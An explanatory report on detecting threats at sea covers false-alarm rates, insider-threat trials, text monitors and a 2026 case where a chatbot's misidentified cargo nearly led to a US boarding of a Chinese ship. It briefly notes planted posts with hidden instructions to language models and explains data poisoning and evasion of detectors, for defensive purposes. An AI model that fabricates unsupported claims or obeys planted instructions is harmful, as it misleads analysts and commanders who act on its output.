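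Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners online and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, mostly in Britain. Five of the interviewees worked at a centre in the defence sector. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently reported security events that had not happened, and only 2 disagreed. Five agreed that the tools frequently missed real events, and 6 disagreed. The answers about missed events are weak evidence, because analysts see false alarms every day but may never learn of an intrusion that raised no alert. One respondent estimated that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200.

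The figure in the title comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of these to what another interviewee called *benign triggers*, in which the tool correctly detects the condition it is looking for, but the condition has a legitimate cause. For example, a tool may report every computer with a vulnerable version of Java, although the company knows about them and has decided to keep them. The interviewees used "false alarm" only for alerts with no security event behind them.

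Both kinds count as false alarms in the arithmetic above because neither concerns a threat, but they need different remedies. An engineer can rewrite a rule that matches the wrong text, like the one that reported a database attack whenever a customer in the furniture business sold a "drop table" ("DROP TABLE" is also the command for deleting a database table). To recognise a benign trigger, analysts need information from outside the detector. One team investigated a flood of unfamiliar network traffic and found that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. The zigzagging *William Butler Yeats* was also a benign trigger, and a more accurate detector would still have flagged it.

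The sample was small and not random, and Alahmadi and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. Only two of the 20 survey respondents reported using machine-learning tools, so most of the complaints probably concern written rules. Anomaly detectors are likely to produce at least as many benign triggers, because they flag anything unusual rather than only what a rule describes as suspicious.

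A more recent measurement is much worse than 99%. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one large centre in which analysts could link only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, to true attacks. This is close to what the ship example gives for one threat a month. There are few other centres to compare it with. The paper reviewed 87 core studies of software that filters or ranks alerts, and only a small number had tested it in a working centre.

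### A detector that looked 96% precise

In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) studied 74,909 alerts that analysts had already judged, a kind of data most researchers lack. The alerts came from 90 days at an Indonesian telecoms operator with more than 100 million subscribers. An isolation forest and an autoencoder ranked them by how unusual they were, using seven fields such as the time of day and whether the alert involved a log-in. Among the 10,487 alerts that the isolation forest ranked highest, 96% were threats.

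The isolation forest's 96% precision would not carry over to a watch centre where threats are rare. About half of the operator's 74,909 alerts were threats, because other software had already filtered the data. The isolation forest selected roughly a quarter of these threats and about 1.1% of the harmless alerts. At those rates, 20,000 tracks with 10 threats would produce two or three real alerts and about 230 false ones, a precision of about 1%. The isolation forest also missed more than 27,000 threats in the operator's data. A stricter cut-off of 1,000 alerts raised precision to 99.9% but found less than 3% of the threats.

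Most of the performance came from one of the seven fields, the category that the operator's alert system had assigned to each alert. Ghifiardi and Rachman measured how well this category alone separated threats from harmless alerts. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless alert. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The category alone reached 0.995, so it separated the two groups almost perfectly.

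Ghifiardi and Rachman kept the field in their main results and removed it in a separate test. Without it, the isolation forest's AUC fell from 0.713 to 0.407 and the autoencoder's from 0.715 to 0.432. Both scores were worse than chance, meaning that harmless alerts tended to look more unusual than threats. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the field is necessary. It also suggests that the anomaly detectors contributed little themselves. If the category reflects earlier verdicts, or if analysts tend to follow it, the high AUC may show agreement with the alert system more than success at finding threats. Ghifiardi and Rachman call for an audit of the first possibility before anyone uses the models in daily work.

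Even the 96% is in doubt, because the study's tables contradict each other. In one table, 99.9% of the 1,000 alerts that the isolation forest ranked highest are threats, but in another, only 37.7% of its top 826 are. The verdicts may also be unreliable. When three of the operator's analysts judged the same 2,000 alerts again without seeing the earlier verdicts, one escalated 62% and another 17%.

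The same two models failed at a second organisation, an Indonesian government health agency with different alert software. Some of the seven fields did not exist there, so the researchers used the nearest equivalents. About 61% of the alerts that the isolation forest selected were threats, compared with 66% of all the agency's alerts, so a random selection would have done slightly better. A naval headquarters that adopted another country's detector could have the same problem if its radar and AIS feeds recorded data differently.

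### PRODIGAL, a trial with planted insiders

American defence researchers lacked known threats in the early 2010s, so they planted some. In the summer of 2011 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched ADAMS, a programme to detect insiders before they did damage. Defense One's *DARPA program seeks early detection of insider threats* (2011) noted that investigators usually discover the pattern of events behind such a case only afterwards. Researchers built a prototype called PRODIGAL under this programme.

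*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes tests on 16 months of computer activity by 5,500 real users at an unnamed organisation. The data covered log-ins, emails, file copies, printing and web visits, and came to about 1,000 events per user per active day. A separate red team, playing the attackers, added malicious actions to the records of suitable users. It planted up to five cases a month and 54 in all, based on 28 scenarios. The developers learned the details only after their software had produced its scores.

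PRODIGAL scored each user's daily activity with a large set of detectors, including isolation forests, and combined the results into one ranking. The combination came within 5% of the best individual detector for each case, which the researchers could identify only in hindsight. It also did better than detectors the developers had designed for specific suspected scenarios, such as an "ambitious leader" who recruits colleagues to gain access to every part of the data to be stolen. This supports using general anomaly detection when nobody knows what form the next threat will take.

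Goldberg and colleagues mainly report the AUC, which they acknowledge may be a poor guide when threats are very rare. If each of the 5,500 users worked 20 days a month, the software would rank 110,000 user-days a month. A malicious day that ranked above 99% of the others would still have about 1,100 ahead of it. It is more useful for an analyst to find at least one day from each case near the top of the list and work out the rest from there. The researchers also counted how many planted days appeared in the top 5, 10, 50 and so on, which is closer to what a team with limited time needs to know.

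The trial could not measure true precision or false-alarm rates, because nobody knew whether any of the 5,500 users were really stealing data. If one of them was, an alert on that person counted as an error. Each planted case lasted no longer than a month, although about a third of known insider cases develop over a month or more. PRODIGAL is still one of the better public tests in this field, because the red team worked independently and used real activity as the background. The data ended in February 2014, so the results are weak evidence of how well current detectors or insiders would do.

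### How threats escape

A stricter detection threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Axelsson illustrates this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), an earlier version of his argument, with the example of classifying everything with a large red nose as a clown. This finds all the clowns but also includes Rudolph the reindeer. A stricter definition would exclude Rudolph but miss some clowns.

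The following invented figures show how this might work for the 20,000 tracks with 10 threats. The second row is the original example.

| Threats detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Threats that raise no alert | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 600 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 90% | 1% | 200 | 1 | 4% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 20 | 4 | 23% |
| 30% | 0.01% | 2 | 7 | 60% |

A manager who looks only at precision would choose the last row, where seven of the ten threats are missed. Precision is low in the second row, but that may be acceptable if a check takes two minutes and a severed cable costs millions. The choice depends on how many more false alarms the centre must check to find each additional threat. Moving from the third row to the second adds 3 real alerts and 180 false ones, or 60 false alarms per additional threat.

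A lenient threshold only helps if somebody checks the alerts. Suppose the team gets 209 alerts, has time for 100 and picks them at random. On average it will reach about four of the nine real ones. The centre then finds just over 40% of all threats, although the detector flags 90%. Sorting the alerts by urgency improves on this if the order is good. According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts resort to rules that suppress whole classes of alerts, which creates blind spots that a skilled attacker can use.

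Retraining the detector to ignore known harmless anomalies is a more careful approach, but it can also cause the detector to miss threats. Van de Werken (2025), in *Reducing uninteresting anomalies*, tested a method that takes examples of an unwanted kind of alert, generates artificial variations of them and adds these to the normal training data. Around 50 real examples were enough for good results. In favourable conditions, the retrained models accepted more than 90% of the unwanted anomalies as normal and still detected most of the others. But this worked well only when the unwanted anomalies were clearly different from the rest. The tests used cybersecurity and medical data, and at sea the difference may be small. A detector that learns to ignore tankers drifting with engine trouble may also ignore a tanker that drifts slowly with its anchor on the seabed.

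Other threats never look unusual. A fishing boat that works for a maritime militia can fish for most of the day, and as Goldberg and colleagues note, malicious actions are usually a small part of what an insider does on a computer. The average over a day or a voyage then looks normal. A shorter period would make the malicious hour stand out more, but it would also give the detector many more records to score, and so more chances to raise a false alarm. The telecoms data without the category field is an extreme case, since the threats there looked more normal than the harmless alerts. No threshold would have solved this, because lowering it would have let in harmless alerts faster than threats.

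The third cause lies outside the model, which can score only what a sensor has recorded. Detection rates normally leave out threats that no sensor recorded. Suppose 10 hostile ships appear in the data and 9 of them raise alerts, while another 5 sail without AIS through an area with no radar coverage. The detector's rate is 90%, but the watch centre has found 9 of 15 threats, or 60%. Data cleaning can hide further gaps, as it did in the Danish study. A watch centre can reduce the problem by showing coverage gaps on the map, so that operators don't mistake an area without working sensors for one without ships.

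### When a second source helps

Suppose the watch centre adds a second source that, like the first, detects 90% of threats and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that the two sources' errors are independent. If the centre raises an alert when either source does, it detects 99% of the threats but gets about 400 false alarms a day. If it requires both to agree, it detects 81% of the threats and gets only about 2 false alarms a day. Compared with using one source, requiring agreement raises precision from 4% to 80% but misses roughly one more threat a day.

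The second result depends heavily on the two sources being independent. The next table keeps detection at 81% and changes only how often the second source repeats a false alarm from the first.

| False alarms that the second source repeats | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 2 | 80% |
| 10% | 20 | 29% |
| 50% | 100 | 7% |
| All | 200 | 4% |

PRODIGAL's method first collected the most anomalous user-days from every detector, then favoured combinations of detectors whose biases were uncorrelated. Two isolation forests with the same features tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

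Detectors that disagree are not necessarily a good combination. In the telecoms study, Ghifiardi and Rachman sorted the alerts into 503 groups with identical values in the seven fields. The isolation forest's 32 highest-ranked groups and the autoencoder's top 32 had none in common. The researchers call this "coverage insurance", since each model finds cases that the other misses. But a centre that required both to agree would have had nothing to check, and one that accepted either would have had a longer queue. The researchers also report that every alert selected by both the isolation forest and a third model, trained by rewards, was a threat, but their own analyst test lists only 39.6% of the 149 alerts in that overlap as threats.

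For ships, a second source helps most when the first has made a measurement error. If a faulty receiver places a tanker on top of a cable, coastal radar will show the tanker elsewhere, and the analyst can close the alert. A second commercial AIS service may not help if it buys data from the same receiver as the first. Another sensor also does not help when the measurement is correct and the cause is innocent. If a tanker's engine fails, AIS, radar and a satellite image will all show it stopped over the cable, and a system that counts agreeing sources may rate the alert as more serious. To close such an alert, the analyst needs a different kind of information, such as a repair report or a berth schedule.

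## How text monitoring works and where its errors come from

Much of the evidence about what a crew intends is text, such as the repair report or berth schedule that explains why a tanker stopped. Text monitors collect, translate and condense this material. The analyst receives a sentence that is easier to understand than an anomaly score, but each step leaves out something that might have changed its meaning.

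### From a post to a summary

Suppose a worker in a Russian-speaking port writes online, "They say a ship came in last night, but I only saw a tug." A monitor collects the post because it names the port, and translates it into English. An extraction program then records a ship as the actor, an arrival as the event, the port as the place and last night as the time. The post also adds one to the day's count of posts about ships in that port. A language model then summarises the day's records as "Local sources report that a ship arrived overnight." An analyst who reads only this summary doesn't learn that the worker was repeating a rumour and had seen only a tug.

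| Step | What it passes on | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Texts that match the chosen sources, languages and search terms | Everything else, including private groups and posts deleted before the software reached them |
| Translation | The text in the analyst's language | Tone, wordplay and distinctions that the second language lacks |
| Extraction | A record of who did what, where and when | The original wording, including "they say" and "but" |
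| Burst detection | Terms or topics that appear far more often than usual | What the posts claim, and single posts that nobody repeats |
| Summary | A few sentences | Most of the sources, and often the disagreements between them |

Not every monitor has all five steps, and some count posts before translating them. Recordings need an extra step at the start, transcription, before a text-based language model can process them (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*). A transcription program can easily get a ship's name wrong.

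The gain from such software can be large. Fortune (2024) describes a Silicon Valley firm that, long before the boom in generative AI, collected and analysed unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking under contract, with results that far exceeded those of human analysts alone. But even a wide search finds only what its terms match, so a monitor that looks for "warship" will miss a post about "that big grey thing by the pier".

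### Counting posts

A burst detector uses the number of posts that usually mention a term as its baseline. A simple version assumes that daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean, so the anomaly score is

z = (k − λ) / √λ

where k is the day's count and λ is the usual mean.

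Suppose a port's name appears with the word "warship" in an average of 20 posts a day. Under the Poisson assumption, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so a count of 45 is 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. A count of 45 or more would occur by chance on about one day in a million, so the system raises an alert.

The analyst opens the posts and finds that 28 of them copy one other post in the set. That leaves 17 independent posts, slightly fewer than the usual 20. The analyst can treat the day as ordinary if the baseline also excludes copies. If half of the usual 20 were copies, the correct baseline would be 10, and 17 would be 2.2 standard deviations above it. A count that high occurs on about one day in 37, which may justify only a quick look.

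The Poisson assumption in this example is wrong because people on social media react to each other, so their posts are not independent and the counts vary more than the formula allows. If past counts for this term had a standard deviation of 12, a count of 45 would be only 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Operators can avoid this mistake by measuring the spread in past data instead of taking the square root of the mean.

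Even a correct formula produces many false alarms if the system monitors many terms. Suppose it follows 5,000 terms, each averaging 20 posts a day, and raises an alert at three standard deviations above the mean, which works out to 34 posts or more. Chance alone will produce about 13 alerts a day.

Burst detectors miss events that few people write about. If one fisherman posts a clear photograph of a submarine and nobody shares it, the count rises by only one. Deleting copies also loses information, because 28 people repeating the same claim within a day may be a sign of public alarm or an organised campaign. It is better to show the analyst the counts with and without copies. The count without copies may still be too high, since software that compares wording often fails to recognise a paraphrase or translation as a copy.

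### Many reports from one source

Copies can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that a warship is in port at 1 to 20, and that a post reporting it there is four times as likely to appear if the ship is in port as if it isn't. One such post raises the odds to 4 to 20, a probability of about 17%. Three independent posts raise them to 64 to 20, or about 76%. But if the second and third writers copied the first, the probability stays at 17%, because they would have copied the claim whether or not it was true.

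It's hard to tell from a summary whether its sources are independent. "Several sources report a warship" may refer to three people who saw it from the quay, or to a local newspaper, a news agency that quoted the newspaper, and a blog that quoted the agency. If an ally reads the summary and repeats the claim in a public bulletin, the monitor may collect the bulletin and count it as another source for the same claim.

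A monitor can reduce this problem by linking each claim to the earliest text that contains it and counting origins instead of documents. This works less well when the origin is a private message or when journalists don't name their source.

### Misreadings

Translating Russian into English can remove the distinction between a warship, which Russian speakers mostly call *korabl*, and a civilian vessel, which they mostly call *sudno*, because "ship" is a normal translation of both. Russian also has no articles, so translation software has to add "a" or "the" before "ship", which affects whether two posts seem to be about the same vessel. Military jargon is another difficulty because ordinary words can have specialised meanings. A "contact" at sea, for example, is an object that a sensor has detected. Johansson and Riihonen report that a NATO exploratory team on language models highlighted the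 need for accurate knowledge of military language.

Negation can cause worse errors because it reverses the meaning. An extraction program can record an arrival from "The harbour master denied that a warship had docked" because the sentence mentions a warship, a docking and a place. It can similarly record a planned or feared event as one that happened, for example when residents threaten to protest if a warship docks.

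An ironic comment means the opposite of what it literally says. If a boat circles over a cable for three hours and a resident writes "just fishing, of course", a system that takes the comment literally will record the innocent explanation the resident was mocking. People miss irony too, especially in a foreign language, but a person who reads the whole thread is more likely to notice it than one who sees only the extracted record.

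Text monitors can misidentify what a name refers to. LÉ *William Butler Yeats* is named after a poet, so a monitor that searches for "Yeats" may pick up school essays and literary festivals, and it may detect a burst of posts every year around his birthday on 13 June. Ships can also share a name or change it. If an extraction program assigns a post to the wrong ship, the record still looks complete, so the analyst may check the wrong vessel's track.

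Monitors can misread dates in much the same way. A monitor that treated the publication date as the date of the event would have placed the *Minfudingyu* off Taiwan nearly eight weeks after the aircraft found it there. An analyst who then checked the report against ship tracks for the publication date might have found no such boat and dismissed a correct report as false.

### Statements that no source contains

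All of these errors come from misreading the text. A language model can also make up a statement that was not in the text, which is usually called a hallucination. The model produces text one piece at a time, choosing likely continuations based on patterns in its training data. These continuations are often true, but false ones can be just as fluent.

Developers try to limit this by giving the model relevant documents and telling it to answer from them. This helps, but the model can still combine the documents wrongly. For example, if one document lists a ship's port calls and another describes smugglers who use one of those ports, the model might write in a summary that the ship is carrying the smugglers' goods. An analyst who checks only that the ship, the port and the smugglers exist will find a source for each and not notice that neither document supports the connection. An adversary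 can also plant false posts, or posts that contain hidden instructions to the model.

Repeating a question is a poor way to check a language model's answer. Johansson and Riihonen asked Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4 Turbo, which military documents would be worth summarising. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the answer included new types of document for no apparent reason. They consider this inconsistency a major concern for military use. Even consistent answers would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the same model given the same documents may repeat the same mistake.

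A language model's answers also depend on how it is questioned. Copilot first described language models as a good tool for realistic wargames, but after further questions from the researchers, it described them as producing incorrect information and having difficulty with complex scenarios. In another conversation, it first suggested using them for real-time situation reports, then after more prompting described them as better suited to long-term analysis. These answers are weak evidence of what language models can do, because they are a model's own descriptions rather than test results. But they do show that an analyst who stops after the first answer may get a more confident one than an analyst who keeps asking.

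### Measuring the errors

Johansson and Riihonen also had Copilot summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. They found that it performed well and kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats. This is encouraging, but it rests on two readers' judgement of three texts and does not give an error rate. The model is several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

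To get an error rate for event extraction, people have to read a sample of texts and list the events themselves. Suppose they find 100 events, and the software produces 90 records, of which 72 are correct. Its precision is 80%, and it has found 72% of the events. Both figures depend on what counts as correct. If a record with the right ship but the wrong date counts, the figures will overstate how well the software works for an analyst who needs to match the report to a track.

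Readers can check a summary by splitting it into single claims and seeing whether the sources support each one. They also need to list what the summary left out, since a model that writes very little will make few false claims. The share of correct claims can still be misleading, because a summary with 19 correct claims out of 20 is 95% accurate even if the wrong claim is the only one that a commander acts on.

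Errors also accumulate from step to step. If translation preserves a claim 95% of the time, extraction records it correctly 90% of the time and the summary repeats it correctly 95% of the time, about 81% of claims are still correct after all three steps. These figures are invented and the calculation assumes independent errors, but it shows why a good test result for the summary step alone is weak evidence that the sentence the analyst reads is accurate. Testers need to compare that sentence with the original post.

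### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated in the American military. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and their sources said that the report was wrong.

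According to Ynetnews, which retells the CNN story in detail, the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, into a chatbot. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

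The second use of AI added no evidence, but it probably made the first error harder to notice. A chatbot's answer looks like something to check until it is put in the format of an official report, which makes it look as if somebody has already checked it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes commanders treating the report as accurate and preparing to stop the ship.

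Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the CNN passage in which four sources spoke of plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and another source, said that military aircraft were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off. One source said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

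Much of what an investigator would want to know is not public.

| Subject | What the sources told CNN | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo | The chatbot misidentified it | What it was and where the ship was taking it |
| System | It combined open sources with classified signals intelligence | Which chatbot it was, and whether it was a commercial or a government product |
| Analyst | The analyst asked about the manifest and used AI again to write the report | The exact question, the full answer and what the analyst checked |
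| Discovery | Officials looked more closely shortly before the operation | What made them look, and what evidence exposed the error |

The accounts even differ on whether the analyst noticed the mistake. The Maritime Executive reports that the analyst did not, while TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* describes this as unclear. The TechRadar article adds that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

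The known facts don't establish whether the error was a hallucination, as several outlets call it. The chatbot may have generated a nuclear connection that was in none of its sources. It may also have misclassified a description of ordinary industrial goods, since vacuum pumps and high-strength aluminium are used in both nuclear programmes and civilian factories, or repeated a false claim from a source. The remedy depends on the cause, because checking the answer against its sources would expose a made-up connection but not a false claim already in them.

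This error came from a language-model chatbot answering an analyst's question about cargo, not from an unsupervised detector comparing the ship's movements with a baseline, so a stricter alert threshold would not have prevented it. But false reports can still far outnumber real threats when the threats are rare. Suppose one ship in 100,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and a chatbot wrongly reports them on one harmless ship in 1,000. There would be about 100 false reports for every real shipment. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would have made a true report more likely, but the public accounts do not describe any.

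The coverage of this case is itself an example of many reports from one source. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, relies on CNN, as do the accounts in Ynetnews, TechRadar and The Maritime Executive. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) retold the story in October. All these articles go back to the same anonymous sources, and the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. A monitor that counted articles would still rate the claim as widely confirmed. The story may well be accurate, but the number of outlets repeating it is not evidence that it is.

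Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senior senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote a letter asking for inspectors general to investigate. They based the request on public reporting, so the letter adds no independent confirmation either. They wrote of a "potential" hallucination, which is more careful than many of the headlines. The letter also mentions reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. If those reports are right, that was a different kind of error, because outdated data can produce a wrong answer even when the software invents nothing.

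The frequency of such errors is unknown. According to Ynetnews, one of CNN's sources said that the Chinese ship was not an isolated case, but gave no number. These tools are widely used, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy promotes their use. TechRadar cites department figures that more than 1.3 million people had used its GenAI.mil service, entering tens of millions of prompts in five months. If one answer in 100,000 contained a serious error that nobody caught, 20 million prompts would produce 200 such errors.

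It may not matter much whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The same article notes that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and that no single standard exists for verifying the output. Some veteran officials worry that younger analysts trust the tools too readily.

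If the report had marked the cargo claim as a chatbot's conclusion and quoted the relevant line of the manifest, its first reader could have checked the claim. That reader might still have been wrong about what the goods were for, but could have asked a specialist before anyone sent aircraft.

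## How an adversary can mislead the detector

In the public accounts, the error about the Chinese ship was an accident. An adversary could cause similar errors on purpose to make a harmless ship look dangerous or a hostile one look harmless.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards institute, sets out standard terms for such attacks. In *poisoning*, the attacker inserts or alters some of the training data while the model is learning. In *evasion*, the attacker shapes an input so that the trained model gets it wrong. An attack on *integrity* makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as a normal score for a hostile ship. An attack on *availability* stops the system from being useful to its operators, for example by raising more false alarms than they can check. A single false ship track can serve as more than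 one of these attacks, because the detector may score it and later learn from it.

| Point of attack | What the adversary must control | Resulting error | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A transmitter near the ships, or a feed of ship positions | Ships in the wrong place, or ships that do not exist | A sensor that does not depend on the same signal |
| Training data | A share of the records the detector learns from | Hostile behaviour becomes part of the baseline | Limits on each source, and held-back reference data |
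| Scored activity | Its own ships or accounts, and some idea of what looks normal | A miss | Independent sensors and, to some extent, robust training |
| Text | Many accounts, or one document that the monitor collects | A false claim, or a missing one | Records of origin, and limits on what the model can do |
| Analysts' attention | Enough signals, ships or posts to raise many alerts | A real alert that nobody checks | Grouping alerts that have a common cause |

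### False positions and ships that were not there

A ship works out its position from satellite signals and broadcasts the result over AIS. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals. *Spoofing* means sending false signals so that a sensor, here the ship's satellite receiver, records something untrue. Spoofing can therefore make a ship broadcast a false position even when its crew is honest and its AIS transmitter works perfectly.

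After the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, ships in the Gulf appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian soil. Hunt (2026) reports in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* that the shipping intelligence firm Windward found more than 1,100 ships with disrupted navigation that day. Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 incidents affecting 655 vessels up to 3 March, each typically lasting three to four hours. The firms evidently define disruption differently, since Windward found more ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence did in four.

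The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) quotes a witness at a UK parliamentary hearing who said 970 ships a day were jammed in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026. That figure is hard to reconcile with US naval data showing about 30 transits of the strait a day in late September. The witness may have been counting ships across the whole Gulf, many of them at anchor.

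Much of this interference was easy to recognise. *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz* (Jacobs) describes hundreds of ships shown in near-perfect circles, some of them on land, which a simple rule can catch. A harder case appeared off the United Arab Emirates on 10 March, when ships seemed to sail in straight lines towards the strait. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking platform MarineTraffic identified these tracks as false by comparing them with the ships' reported headings and with other movements at the same time. A large ship's heading normally comes from its compass, which satellite interference does not affect, so a ship that points north while its track runs east probably has a false position.

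Whoever caused this interference may not have been targeting a detector, or even the ships. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* suspect that several coastal states, possibly including the Emirates and Qatar, are responsible, and note that jamming can disrupt strikes by satellite-guided weapons. An analyst who identifies a track as spoofed therefore still doesn't know who spoofed it or whether the ship has anything to hide.

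Other false tracks involve no ship. In February 2021 AIS showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona, but the Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. AIS messages contain much more than a position and a speed, and Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes a pattern in the Swedish messages that set them apart from real broadcasts. Its analysts searched a global database for the same pattern and found it in tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

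The analysts then found satellite images that matched the tracks in time and place for 15 ships from seven countries. In each case the sea was empty where AIS showed a warship. Images matched to the same ships' ordinary broadcasts always showed a ship in the right place, which makes it unlikely that the satellites had simply missed the warships. One radar image shows two Norwegian trawlers, 27 and 35 metres long, but not the 100-metre US survey ship *Bruce C. Heezen*, which AIS placed nearby. For the other 80 or so vessels, the evidence is mainly the message pattern. The search would have missed any forgeries that lacked this pattern, so the count of 100 is not an estimate of the total.

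Global Fishing Watch does not know how the false positions entered the data. They came only from antennas on land, never from satellites. A receiver in Gdynia, Poland, supposedly picked up a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away, although such antennas seldom reach beyond 60 miles. The forger may therefore never have transmitted anything by radio. Public AIS sites accept data from contributors and pass it on to other providers. In an earlier, harmless case, someone running simulated sailing races fed made-up yacht positions into one of these sites.

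Crews can also falsify their own tracks. In February 2023, four tankers broadcast elaborate false voyages in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away, according to a separate analysis by Global Fishing Watch. An unsupervised detector is a poor defence against this because it scores a false track as normal if the track copies an ordinary voyage.

A provenance record would help by showing which antenna received a message and how the message reached the watch centre. Software could then automatically reject a ship reported near Kiel if only the Gdynia antenna had received its messages. The record would not have exposed all the false warships, because antennas close to the supposed positions reported some of them.

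An independent sensor provides stronger evidence, but only if it covered the area at the time. The European radar satellites that the analysts used reliably detect ships longer than 50 metres and image any given place in Europe about every other day. A false track that lasts six hours therefore has roughly a one in eight chance of coinciding with an image. In November 2020, AIS showed the destroyer USS *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian waters, but so briefly that no image was available for comparison. Coastal radar does not have such gaps close to shore. However, even separate sensors can fail together. Schuler reports that in March 2026 an EU maritime security centre warned that the disruption in the Gulf had also affected radar and communications.

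### Why a silent ship proves little

Instead of broadcasting a false position, a crew can switch AIS off. A missing signal gives analysts reason to look at a ship, but it has many innocent explanations. Warships have no general duty to broadcast, and a ship may be out of a receiver's range. Hunt reports that interference in the Gulf caused some tankers to "go dark", meaning that their AIS signals stopped or nobody could detect them.

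Fear of attack is another good reason a captain may turn off AIS. The Joint Maritime Information Center, or JMIC (2026), which warns merchant ships of dangers in the Middle East, said in an advisory of 24 September that ships in the Gulf of Oman were expected to keep AIS on "unless constrained by security threats". The same advisory lists three attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz within four days, one of them fatal.

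*Sea-cret Agents* (Bavikadi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 800,000 "dark activity" events a month worldwide in 2020–2022, and steep increases since. If one event in 10,000 concealed sabotage, there would be 80 such cases a month among nearly 800,000 others, many of which would involve smuggling or illegal fishing. When many ships in an area go silent, an analyst can conclude less from any one ship's silence, so a saboteur may choose to operate there.

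Finding a ship that has stopped transmitting is often more useful than debating why it stopped. Bavikadi and colleagues developed software that takes a ship's movements before it went dark, applies rules learned from past traffic and proposes areas to search. It found nearly all the test tracks while covering less than half the area that machine-learning methods needed. However, the test used recorded AIS tracks from the Black Sea as the correct answers, so it measured how well the software predicts the movements of ships that were still transmitting, and a crew that is hiding may behave differently than usual.

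### How far poisoned data can move a baseline

Each retraining to keep up with drift also gives an adversary a chance to poison the training data. The adversary only has to add new records that the detector accepts, and needs no access to the model or to old records.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much damage this can do to a very simple detector. Its baseline is a single point, the average of its training records, and it flags any record farther than a radius r from this centre. Suppose the records are the places where ships cross a cable and r is 10 nautical miles, so a crossing 12 nautical miles from the centre raises an alert. If an adversary's ships keep crossing just inside the limit on the same side, they raise no alerts, but each crossing pulls the average a little towards that side.

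Harmless ships pull it back. Let ν be the adversary's share of incoming records and D the distance the centre has moved. Each hostile record pushes the centre outwards by an amount proportional to r at most, while an average harmless record pulls it back in proportion to D. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, which gives the limit

D = rν / (1 − ν)

On average the centre cannot move farther than this, however long the adversary continues. The middle column of the table gives the limit for a radius of 10 nautical miles. The right-hand column gives the limit if the system also learns only from records within 10 nautical miles of the *original* centre. In that case, the same calculation gives a limit of rν.

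| Adversary's share of records | Largest average shift | Largest average shift with the original centre as a second check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 miles | 0.5 miles |
| 15% | 1.8 miles | 1.5 miles |
| 50% | 10 miles | 5 miles |
| 75% | 30 miles | 7.5 miles |

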